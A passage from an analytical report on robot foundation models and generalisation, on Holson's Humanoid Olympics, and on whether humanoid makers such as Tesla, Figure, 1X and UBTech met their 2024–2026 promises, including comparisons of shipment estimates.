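Zhang and colleagues went further and started a VLA from random weights, which reduced the average number of Calvin tasks it completed from 3.856 to 1.381. Figure's Helix 2.5 also started from random weights but completed 56% of its chores. This is probably because it had learned from a huge collection of human video, while the Calvin model had only robot demonstrations. Robots seem to need broad pretraining, but not necessarily on web data.

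Helix 2.5 is weak evidence against the value of web knowledge, though. Each version did only one chore, so the robot had little need to work out which object an instruction meant, which is where web data helped π0.5.

### How much it helps to know the target

Chen and colleagues measured how much a robot improves when it is shown the correct target. Their vision-language-action model, which combined π0.5's design with Qwen3.5-4B, received instructions such as to reach for the second tool from the left. It completed 27.9% of the tasks in simulation. A version that received an image with a dot on the correct target completed 44.8%, so even perfect marking removed less than a quarter of the failures. When Qwen3.5-4B placed the dots, the robot completed 34.1%.

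The robot also tended to repeat movements from training. When Chen and colleagues asked for a different object in an arrangement from its training, it went for the wrong one 70% of the time, and still did so 44% of the time when a dot marked the right one. Better spatial answers won't help much if the robot repeats those movements regardless.

Choosing the target can matter more on simple tasks. In *Spa-Bench* (2026), physical robots had to follow unfamiliar spatial descriptions to handle objects on a table. Replacing each description with a direct instruction raised success by 28 to 40 percentage points, although the scene and the required movement stayed the same.

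A model can also lose the ability to answer questions as it learns to control a robot. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot data alone cut Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of recognising what is in an image, from 88.87% to 0.04%. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes this kind of forgetting as a general problem with VLAs. Chen and colleagues extracted the multimodal model from the robot-trained π0.5 and found that it scored 0.9% on their spatial questions, where guessing would score 25%. Scores this low suggest the models no longer gave valid answers, so they may still have held useful spatial information that the tests couldn't detect.

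Zhang and colleagues traced part of the mismatch to the vision encoder, which turns images into numbers for the rest of the model. With the encoder fixed during robot training, Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded 27.6% of the time in SimplerEnv. Training the encoder beforehand to help predict real robots' movements raised this to 45.7%. When the encoder was also kept fixed during that extra training, the gain was only 0.4 points. Controlling an arm evidently requires visual features beyond those that help a model describe a scene.

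The evidence therefore suggests that answering spatial questions and controlling a robot are distinct but overlapping abilities. Both require identifying and locating a target, but handling the target also requires much that training on spatial questions doesn't provide.

### An experiment that could settle it

A controlled experiment would start with several copies of one multimodal model. Researchers would give some copies different amounts of spatial training and give the others matching amounts of training on unrelated questions. They would then use the same robot data to turn every copy into a vision-language-action model (VLA), testing each copy's spatial skill before and after this step to see how much it retained.

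Physical robots would then attempt two kinds of task. Some would involve a target that is hard to identify but easy to handle, such as the third cup from the left, and others an obvious target that is hard to handle, such as a tight bottle cap. If one ability underlies both kinds of task, more spatial training should improve both. If identifying and handling objects are separate abilities, the training should mainly improve tasks where the target is hard to identify.

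Researchers would need roughly 400 attempts per version on each kind of task to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%. Figure's test of Helix 2.5 used 420 per version, so a large company could run a test of this size. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because the effects measured so far are about as small as the differences between laboratories. No published study seems to have done all this.

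### What each forecast can claim

Supporters of the multimodal-scaling forecast can claim that better models will help robots find the right object and plan a chore, but a higher score on MMSI-Bench isn't a sign that robots will soon fold towels reliably.

The interaction-data forecast has stronger evidence on handling objects. Data from other robots helped π0.5 with both familiar and unfamiliar objects, while web data was a clear help only with unfamiliar ones. But Helix 2.5 doesn't yet show that robots can do without web knowledge, because Figure hasn't tested it on objects and instructions that its training didn't cover.

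The main lesson for the simulation forecast is that higher scores from synthetic spatial questions count as progress in closing the physical reasoning gap only if a robot also performs better.

The vision-encoder result fits the predictive-architecture forecast's claim that robots need a different kind of visual description. But ordinary training on robot movements produced the improvement, so the result doesn't show that robots need a JEPA.

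People who expect slower progress can fairly say that rapid gains on spatial benchmarks don't show that useful robots are close, but the same reasoning rules out using a low GST-Bench score as evidence that such robots are far away.

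## Whether robots can do what they were not trained to do

Forecasters also disagree about how much robots can do beyond what they were trained to do. If robots need new recordings for every chore in every home, they will be unable to do most physical work for a long time, however fast the datasets grow. But companies could sell useful robots long before recording every chore and home if the robots can apply what they learned elsewhere.

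A robot can face four kinds of novelty. Suppose one has learned to wash mugs in a company's test kitchen:

- A new place would be a stranger's kitchen with the same sort of mugs.
- A new object would be a wine glass.
- A new body would be a different robot running the same model, perhaps with longer arms.
- A new task would be peeling a carrot.

A new object can also require a new movement. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, gave Understanding AI the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles. The robot may never have learned the movement that buckles require.

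### New places and new objects

Companies have made the most progress in getting robots to work in new places. Florence considers the problem of changing backgrounds basically solved, at least at Generalist. In March 2026 the company had a robot put a phone into its box and take it out again at an NVIDIA conference, and said it hadn't trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that this was the most impressive demonstration they saw there. Their reaction also shows how low expectations had been, since a change in lighting was enough to make many earlier robots fail.

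Whole chores are harder, as Helix 2.5's 56% success rate in thirty unfamiliar homes shows.

π0.5's results showed that robots have little trouble with new objects when a familiar movement will do, but commercial robots often still need some training. In May, Understanding AI's reporter saw a robot from the Chinese company Galbot picking boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse. Galbot had to train it on every new product, which the company said took only five minutes per product. At that rate, a warehouse that added 20 products a week would need less than two hours of training a week. The robot's slowness was a bigger problem. It took about 40 seconds to deliver each box, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

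### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

The 15 everyday challenges that Brooks cited come from Benjie Holson, who published them in September 2025 and demonstrated them himself. He grouped them into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal. The tasks included turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson chose tasks that he thought would need new techniques. At the time, robots mostly learned a task of 10 to 30 seconds by copying hundreds of recordings of it. They had no sense of touch and little control over individual fingers, and he guessed they were accurate to within one to three centimetres. To win a medal, a company had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

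He expected the hardest tasks to take a year to 18 months. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them in three and a half months, though slowly and with an average success rate of 52%. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company gave a model based on π0.6 further training on each task, mostly with less than nine hours of data. Training it to turn the sock inside out took 176 successful examples.

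Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports 11 completed tasks. Physical Intelligence's own count is lower because it excludes peeling an orange, which its robot did with a metal tool although the rules forbid tools for that task. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a robot from Star Motion Era peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, but gives no success rate.

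A medal requires only one success, so a robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of producing a winning video within three attempts. Holson told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

The medals are therefore good evidence that robots can learn difficult tasks quickly, but not that they can do tasks without training, because Physical Intelligence had trained its robots on all ten. The company's comparison with an ordinary multimodal model is better evidence about transfer. That model received the same kind of task-specific training but lacked π0.6's pretraining on robot data. It didn't succeed at any of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the model based on π0.6. Experience with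 other tasks had evidently made the new ones much easier to learn, as the interaction-data forecast predicts.

The result also counts against Brooks's argument about touch. Holson learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots have no force sensors. A camera on the wrist shows how the fingers and the object deform, so the robot can judge how hard it is pressing a knife on the bread by how much the knife bends. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

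### The harder tasks of January 2026

Holson's second set also has 15 tasks. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he calls it a response to progress that came about a year and three months sooner than he expected. In some tasks, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering in a nail or throwing a yo-yo, a robot can't make up for clumsiness by working slowly. Others, such as taking out the rubbish or putting a cover on a duvet, take longer or involve larger objects. The robot is allowed ten times as long as Holson took, which is 46 minutes for the duvet.

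Holson also listed the tasks that remained from the first set. No robot had yet gone through a self-closing push door, hung up a dress shirt or peeled an orange by hand. A stricter version of the key task, in which the robot has to turn the keys around within one hand, also remained undone. When he set the shirt task, Holson had guessed that robots were three to ten years away from doing it.

In early September 2026, Understanding AI reported no known announced solution to any of the harder tasks. Figure's thirty-home test later that month came close to one of them, making a bed, but Holson's version of the task also requires a top and a bottom sheet.

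Sceptics can point out that eight months passed without a medal, whereas robots had completed most of the tasks in the first set in less than four. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because it isn't clear how many companies tried. Physical Intelligence had moved on to getting one model to do many tasks without further training on each.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

The result was π0.7, announced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on recordings from many kinds of robot, as well as human video and material from the web. They also included clumsy and failed attempts, which would normally teach a robot bad habits. To prevent this, they labelled robot recordings with the speed of the attempt, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model learns

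p(a | o, C)

which is the probability of a movement a, given recent camera images o and a context C. The context contains the instruction and the labels. When the robot goes to work, its software asks for a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The context can also include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate world model generates.

The labels made poor recordings useful. In a test on folding laundry, the model kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality data. Without the labels, the extra data could make the model worse.

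π0.7's most impressive result is with a new body. Physical Intelligence had many recordings of small, light robots folding laundry. It also had some recordings of the UR5e, a heavy industrial arm, doing other jobs, but none of it folding anything. With two of these arms, π0.7 folded a T-shirt successfully 80% of the time. Ten of the company's best operators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice at teleoperation, then tried to fold shirts with the UR5e for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time.

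On the UR5e, π0.7 did more than replay movements from the smaller robots. Operators of those robots often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the UR5e's larger arms better.

This result favours the optimists more clearly than any other in this section. If it holds for other tasks, a company could record demonstrations on cheap robots that are easy to steer and use them to train expensive ones. But the task and the arms were already in the training data, and only the combination was new. The human score is also a low standard, because the operators were controlling an awkward machine remotely, whereas people folding a shirt with their own hands would hardly ever fail.

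### The air fryer

Ai and colleagues also tried tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data. π0.7 could do some short ones straight away, such as scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping a pair of headphones. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot training data made the model much worse at such tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm.

Longer tasks were harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used instructions from several coached attempts to train a second model to take over the person's role. With that model, the robot did the job about as well as it had with a human coach,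 and nobody had controlled its arms remotely to teach it this task.

The company searched the training data at length to find where the robot had learned about air fryers. It found two recordings from a home where a robot closed an air fryer, and related recordings of a different robot arm in DROID, a public dataset.

This discovery weakens the claim that the task was new. The model's training data already included the fryer and a robot pushing its basket in. As far as anyone knows, the data didn't include the whole task of opening the fryer, putting in a sweet potato and closing it again. π0.7 is therefore better evidence that a robot can combine familiar parts of a task than that it can invent missing ones.

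The search also casts some doubt on the other new tasks. If two recordings of an air fryer were that hard to find, there could easily be a few of a desk fan too. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks their model has seen. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that users won't care where the skill came from if the robot loads the air fryer.

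I think they are right about the user but that the distinction still matters for forecasts. A robot that recombines what it has seen will do well on household chores, which share many movements, and badly on a job whose key movement is missing from its data. It would help to remove every recording of an air fryer, retrain the model and measure how much worse it does. This ablation is fairly simple, but Physical Intelligence hasn't reported doing it.

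### Learning from one demonstration

Two models announced in August 2026 rely on demonstrations instead of instructions. With GEN-1.5, a person demonstrates a task once using a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, alongside what the robot currently sees, and the robot attempts the task immediately, without any change to the model's weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models do the same when a user includes an example in a prompt.

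Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. The rate rose to 83% after a very brief round of training on five minutes of data per task, which changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist describes the process as close to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". That description is fair, but it also limits the claim. The robot must already know how to grip, because a few seconds of video can only show it what to do.

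GEN-1.5 also improvised with new objects. After training on a person sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot used a banana in the same way. With a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes from its pretraining data and found nothing very similar. A search like this can miss actions that nobody described, as the air fryer case suggests. Generalist also doesn't say how often the improvisation worked.

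Skild AI's S1 takes a video of a person doing the task, and can follow long videos. For one test, the company bought a plant, soil and a pot, and a robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after the researchers started recording their demonstration. *Introducing S1* also shows the robot making pancakes and pour-over coffee, neither of which was in its training data. Some of these tasks last up to ten minutes.

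Skild trained two versions of its model on the same 100,000 hours of data, one that takes instructions from a video and one that takes them in words. On new tasks, the video version succeeded at 66% of steps and the other at 9%. When a step failed, people fixed the failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. If the robot had an independent 66% chance at each step, it would finish a ten-step job without help less than 2% of the time. The robot often retries a failed step, and the 66% may already include those retries.

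The comparison still shows how much a demonstration helps, because the two versions had the same data, computing power and basic design. The video version gets footage of someone flipping the pancake, while the other has to generate the movement from a phrase.

S1 performed well when researchers moved objects by up to 30 centimetres or swapped them for others with the same use. It did significantly worse when it had to make half the movements with the opposite arm from the one used in the demonstration. It can apparently adapt a plan to a new layout more easily than it can make a new plan.

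### How optimists and sceptics read the results

Li Yuan (2026) reported in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, said GEN-1.5 reminded him of using the language model GPT-3 for the first time. GPT-3 also made many mistakes, but it showed that one model could pick up new tasks from a prompt, and its successors became far more reliable. On this reading, the 59% matters less than the drop in training needed to reach it, from hours of demonstrations to seconds.

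Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, is more cautious. He says that whether this kind of learning works "depends on how far away the test is from training". A robot that has handled thousands of zips may need only a reminder to open another one.

The companies' own results on new tasks support Fan:

| Model | No demonstration | One demonstration | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
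| π0.7 | 60–80% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GR00T 2 | 40% | 71% | 95% (five) |
| GEN-1.5 | Not reported | 59% | 83% (about 50) |
| Skild's models (share of steps) | 9% | 66% | 86% (2,000) |

The π0.7 range includes familiar tasks on unfamiliar robots. In Skild's row, the 9% and the 86% are for the version that takes instructions in words.

Without a demonstration, success rates range from 9% to 80%. Both the models and the tasks differ, and each company chose its own tasks. A company can raise its score, even unintentionally, by choosing tasks closer to its training data, and none of the companies publishes a measure of how close its tasks are. The trend within each row is more reliable, and it supports the optimists because even one demonstration helps a great deal.

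The sceptics' best evidence is that companies still collect demonstrations when they need a robot to work reliably. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training. It fails at least twice as often on new ones. When Physical Intelligence opened its models to other companies in October 2026, its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) described a process in which customers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it and use its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of metal parts after only four days.

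Holson has moved closer to the optimists' view. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but after seeing the first medals he told Scientific American they were "at least six" years away.

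## What humanoid robot companies forecast for 2024 to 2026 and what happened

Several companies have promised home robots much sooner than Holson expects, and have also promised thousands of humanoids doing useful work in factories. These promises are easier to check than most researchers' forecasts because many included a date and a number.

| Company | Date | Promise | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
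|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agility | September 2023 | First Digits go to partner companies | 2024 | Met |
| Tesla | April 2024 | Optimus does useful work in a Tesla factory | End of 2024 | Missed |
| Tesla | April 2024 | Possible sales to other companies | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Tesla | June 2024 | A thousand or more robots work in its factories | 2025 | Missed |
| Tesla | January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built, or at least several thousand | End of 2025 | Missed |
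| Tesla | January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies | Second half of 2026 | Missed, now about the end of 2027 |
| Figure | February 2025 | Early tests in homes | 2025 | Large published test in September 2026 |
| Figure | Early 2025 | 100,000 robots over four years | Early 2029 | Far behind an even pace |
| Tesla | March 2025 | About 50,000 robots built | 2026 | Out of reach |
| 1X | March 2025 | NEO in a few hundred to a few thousand homes | End of 2025 | Apparently missed |
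| UBTech | 2025 | About 500 industrial humanoids delivered | End of 2025 | Apparently beaten |
| 1X | October 2025 | First NEO deliveries to American homes | 2026 | A few hundred at most by June |
| XPeng | November 2025 | Mass production of Iron | End of 2026 | Due this month |
| Tesla | January 2026 | Production starts on the first large Optimus line | End of 2026 | Met |
| Boston Dynamics | January 2026 | Atlas robots go to Hyundai and Google DeepMind | 2026 | A few hundred at most by June |
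| Agility | January 2026 | Safety system for its first applications | 2026 | Working robots still in enclosures in late summer |
| Unitree | February 2026 | 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids shipped | 2026 | On course, with over 7,000 by June |
| UBTech | 2026 | 5,000 Walker S robots | 2026 | Well behind, with 921 full-size robots sold by June |

The promises that companies kept were about making or delivering robots, and none required a robot to do a wide range of work on its own.

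### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla has made the most ambitious promises. On an earnings call in April 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said its Optimus robot would do useful tasks in a Tesla factory by the end of that year and might go on sale to other companies by the end of 2025. In June he promised that at least a thousand of the robots would be working in Tesla's factories in 2025 (Tangermann, 2026, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*).

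In January 2025 Musk said Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He thought the company would probably fall short but was confident it would make several thousand and have them do useful things. Two months later he told employees to expect about 5,000 in 2025 and about 50,000 in 2026.

Tesla missed even the lower target by a wide margin. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* estimates that several companies, including Tesla, each shipped between 150 and 500. These counts may leave out robots that Tesla kept for itself, but Musk said in January 2026 that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories weren't using it in any material way.

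Tesla did increase production of its Optimus robot in 2026. It stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in May and converted their production line in Fremont, California, to make Optimus. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually 20,000.

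Tesla still cannot reach the target of 50,000 robots for 2026. Even if it had made 1,000 every week from the start of August, it would have only about 22,000 by the end of December.

Lambert reports that Tesla uses the new robots mainly for testing, training and collecting data, not for factory work. The ones in its factories do specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla doesn't plan to sell this version, because the commercial one has to meet stricter standards for durability and reliability.

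Musk gave the latest timetable on the third-quarter earnings call on 21 October 2026. Tesla had begun early production on its high-volume line, he said, but would need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. He expected to start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027, beginning with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, lists three problems that Musk said Tesla had to solve first:

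- The hands need fingers soft enough for delicate objects but tough enough for constant use. A Tesla engineer added that the custom gears weren't yet reliable enough.
- The whole robot has to last. Musk wanted to be sure that it wouldn't wear out after a month of use.
- The AI isn't good enough for open-ended tasks, and Tesla is still changing its basic design.

Tesla also lacks data. Its cars record their surroundings as customers drive them, but it has no similar fleet of robots. It therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) says the robots will first train on human data and then improve through reinforcement learning, both in simulation and in the real world. At 300 robots a week, building them would take 33 to 67 weeks, so the Academy could absorb most of Tesla's output well into 2027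 unless production speeds up.

Between April 2024 and October 2026, Tesla's target date for selling Optimus to outside customers slipped by two years, from about 20 months away to about 14 months away. At Davos in January 2026, Musk expected to be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027, but in October he spoke only of selling to companies. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) warns against expecting large-scale sales in 2027. Tesla disclosed no production figure, orders or revenue for Optimus in its quarterly report.

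### Figure in factories and homes

Figure did better in a factory than in homes. In January 2024 it announced an agreement to bring its humanoids into BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in stages, but didn't say how many robots would work there. In April 2025, Fortune reported that the project was much smaller than Figure's publicity had implied, with a single robot at a time doing one job. Figure disputed the article.

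Seven months later, Figure published results from the deployment. For 11 months, its robots had lifted sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a welding fixture, helping to produce more than 30,000 cars. They had loaded over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour.

The project is better evidence than a demonstration because a production line depended on the robots' work. But the parts were always the same and always went in the same place, so it provides little evidence about whether the robots could do anything else in the factory.

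Figure's promise about homes is harder to judge. In February 2025 Adcock said the company would begin early tests in homes that year, two years ahead of its previous plan. The best public evidence came 19 months later from a test in thirty rented homes, which is very different from selling robots to families for their own homes. Helix 2.5 completed just over half its attempts at three chores.

Figure has fallen furthest behind on volume. In March 2025 it announced a factory line that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and Adcock spoke of shipping 100,000 robots over four years, an average of 25,000 a year. Omdia put Figure's 2025 volume, like Tesla's, at a few hundred robots or fewer.

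Western makers did no better in the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide, more than 97% of them by Chinese companies. All companies outside China, including Figure, Tesla, 1X, Agility and Boston Dynamics, therefore shipped fewer than 600 combined. The total probably excludes robots that companies build for their own use.

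### 1X and its remote operators

1X wants to sell humanoids to households first and collect data as the robots work. In March 2025 its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said a few hundred to a few thousand homes would be testing its robot, NEO, by the end of that year. In October the company was instead taking orders for deliveries in 2026, at $20,000 per robot or $499 a month.

1X has been open about how much human help NEO needs. When the robot can't do a chore on its own, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely and looks through its cameras. The session also produces training data, which should reduce the need for help.

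Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch and found that a person was controlling it for every task she saw. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes. Børnich expected the robot to do most household tasks on its own in 2026, though not all of them well.

A home robot with a remote operator could be useful, especially to someone who can't bend down or lift things. But if the operator needs an hour to do half an hour's housework, the customer is paying for more human labour than the job would take by hand. The operator may live in a country with lower wages, but then the robot has moved the work there without automating it.

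Even by mid-2026, NEO can't have reached more than a few hundred homes, because all companies outside China combined had shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in six months.

### Staged and remotely controlled demonstrations

Most people judge humanoids from videos, which can make a robot look far more capable than it is. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, then explained that the robot couldn't yet do this on its own. That October, at a Tesla event in Los Angeles, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people helped control them remotely. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it, but many viewers of the videos assumed otherwise.

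A remote-controlled demonstration shows that the robot's body can do the job when a person makes the decisions. If an operator can fold a shirt with Optimus, the motors and fingers are good enough for that shirt, and the robot lacks a model to control them. The demonstration doesn't show how long the fingers would last if they folded shirts all day.

A scripted routine is weaker evidence, because the robot repeats recorded movements and would continue unchanged if someone moved the shirt. On the October 2026 call, Musk made this criticism of other companies' videos. He promised that within a month or two he would release a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. 胡 notes that Tesla has rarely shown Optimus doing manual tasks since unveiling its prototype.

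Viewers can also be too suspicious. When the Chinese car maker XPeng presented its humanoid, Iron, in November 2025, the robot walked so naturally that people accused the company of hiding a person inside. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, had staff cut open the covering on the robot's leg to show the machinery. This proved that Iron was a robot that could walk well, but not that it could do any work.

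### Agility and Boston Dynamics

Two older American robot companies have promised less. In September 2023, Agility said the first Digit robots from its new factory would go to partner companies in 2024, and it kept this promise. In June 2024, the logistics company GXO began paying for Digits to move totes at a warehouse in Georgia, and Digit has since done the commercial work that Hurst described to Brooks.

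Agility's long-term plans were a less accurate guide to sales. It designed the factory to eventually make more than 10,000 robots a year, but shipped no more than about 500 in 2025, according to an estimate in Eurasia Magazine. A factory's capacity is an upper limit on sales rather than a forecast of them.

Boston Dynamics, owned by the car maker Hyundai, spent years showing videos of its humanoid robot Atlas running and doing somersaults before offering it for sale. In January 2026 it unveiled a production version and said it had already allocated all of that year's robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Hyundai plans to start using Atlas to sort parts at its Georgia car plant in 2028 and to move it to assembly work in 2030.

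The two-year gap between the first deliveries and regular factory work is unusual in this industry, and it leaves time to find out whether the robot can do the job. Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla, though Musk claims no competitor is close.

### Unitree, UBTech and XPeng

Chinese companies have met more of their targets, partly because their targets were easier to meet. Unitree shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). In February 2026 its founder, Wang Xingxing, forecast shipments of 10,000 to 20,000 for the year. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 7,000 by June, so Unitree should reach at least the lower end of that range.

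Unitree's best-selling humanoid, the G1, is a small robot sold mainly to universities and other researchers, who program it themselves. They want an inexpensive machine that walks reliably, so Unitree's success doesn't depend on robots that can do household chores. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

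AgiBot, based in Shanghai, has grown even faster. It had built 10,000 robots by March 2026 and 20,000 by September. Many of its smaller robots go to companies that rent them out for shows, but its larger ones have begun to work on production lines for electronics and car parts.

UBTech is the most useful Chinese company to compare with Tesla, because it sells full-size humanoids to factories. It aimed to deliver about 500 industrial humanoids in 2025. It sold 1,079 full-size robots that year, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). The company apparently beat its target, though some of those robots may not have gone to industrial customers.

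Counterpoint Research reports that UBTech raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its industrial model, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. In the first half of the year it sold 921 full-size humanoids of all kinds, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). To reach 5,000, it would have to sell more than four times as many in the second half. Companies often deliver more towards the end of the year, but even the original target now looks demanding.

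XPeng promised in November 2025 to begin mass production of Iron by the end of 2026. He Xiaopeng said that a robot hand driving screws in a factory wore out in about a month and cost too much to replace, so Iron would start as a guide, receptionist or shop assistant. XPeng could therefore meet its deadline without a robot that can do factory work.

### What shipment totals count

Headlines about humanoid sales can mislead because research firms define "humanoid" differently. Some count wheeled robots, small robots that amount to toys, or machines that only repeat programmed routines.

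Most estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 are around 15,000. CGTN (2026) reports that Omdia counted just over 13,000 and the research firm IDC about 18,000. For the first half of 2026, IDC counted almost 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000, but this total includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, and only 6,000 were full-size robots that run on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026). A Chinese industry committee gave the highest figure, over 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

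| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | Not reported |
| Counterpoint | About 16,000 (implied by its growth rate) | Over 22,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Not reported | 19,100 |
| IDC | About 18,000 | Almost 25,000 |
| Frost & Sullivan, all humanoids | 35,000 | 36,000 |
| Frost & Sullivan, full-size and AI-driven | Not reported | 6,000 |
| Chinese industry committee | Not reported | Over 40,000 (China only) |

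Comparisons should use figures from the same row. On Frost & Sullivan's own figures, the annual rate roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026. Comparing its 36,000 for half of 2026 with the usual figure of 15,000 for 2025 would suggest an almost fivefold rise.

UBTech's sales explain much of the difference between the counts. According to the Chinese outlet Caijing, Frost & Sullivan credits the company with 13,838 humanoids in 2025 and 870 million yuan in revenue from them. UBTech's 1,079 full-size robots brought in 820 million yuan, or about 760,000 yuan ($109,000) each. The other 12,759 therefore brought in about 50 million yuan, or less than 4,000 yuan (roughly $560) each, a price at which nobody would expect a robot to work in a factory. Without these cheaper robots, Frost & Sullivan's total for 2025 would fall from 35,000 to about 22,000, much closer to the other estimates.

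The use of humanoids is a better measure of physical automation than the number shipped. Counterpoint Research estimates that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or data collection, and another 19% worked as guides or in other services. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together roughly 4,000 robots worldwide.

Similarly, IDC found that research and education, performances and government data-collection centres accounted for 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. Smart Analytics Global, however, puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The two firms may be categorising much the same robots differently, since renting out a robot to dance is both a performance and a commercial use.

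Data-collection centres buy humanoids so that people can steer them through tasks and record the results. Tesla's Academy would use its robots in a similar way. Many of the humanoids made in 2026 were therefore built to collect training data for later ones. Sales to these centres show that the buyers believe the interaction-data forecast, but not that it is correct.

Humanoid sales have grown faster than some outsiders expected. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley forecast around 28,000 humanoid sales in China for the year. IDC counted more than 19,000 there by the end of that month.

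### Why the companies missed their targets

A missed target is evidence of AI's limits only if a much better model, running on the same robots, would have let the company meet it.

| Missed or late promise | Would better AI have been enough? | Other known obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla builds thousands of robots in 2025 | Probably not | Design changes, hands, suppliers |
| Optimus does useful factory work | Partly | Hands and durability |
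| Tesla sells to other companies | No | Hands and durability |
| NEO works in homes without an operator | Largely | Speed, and perhaps touch |
| Digit works among people | No | Safety system |
| UBTech sells 5,000 Walker S robots | Unclear | Demand or production |

Tesla's production problems with Optimus are mostly physical ones that a better AI model would not fix. 易 reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier can hold up the whole robot. The original account, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, describes problems with the hands and with the automated equipment on the line. Suppliers also struggled to maintain quality as volumes rose.

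The limits of Optimus's AI may still have contributed indirectly to the low output. If the robots had been able to do valuable work in 2025, Tesla would have had a reason to build thousands of them despite their flaws. Because they couldn't, each early robot would soon have been out of date without having earned Tesla any money.

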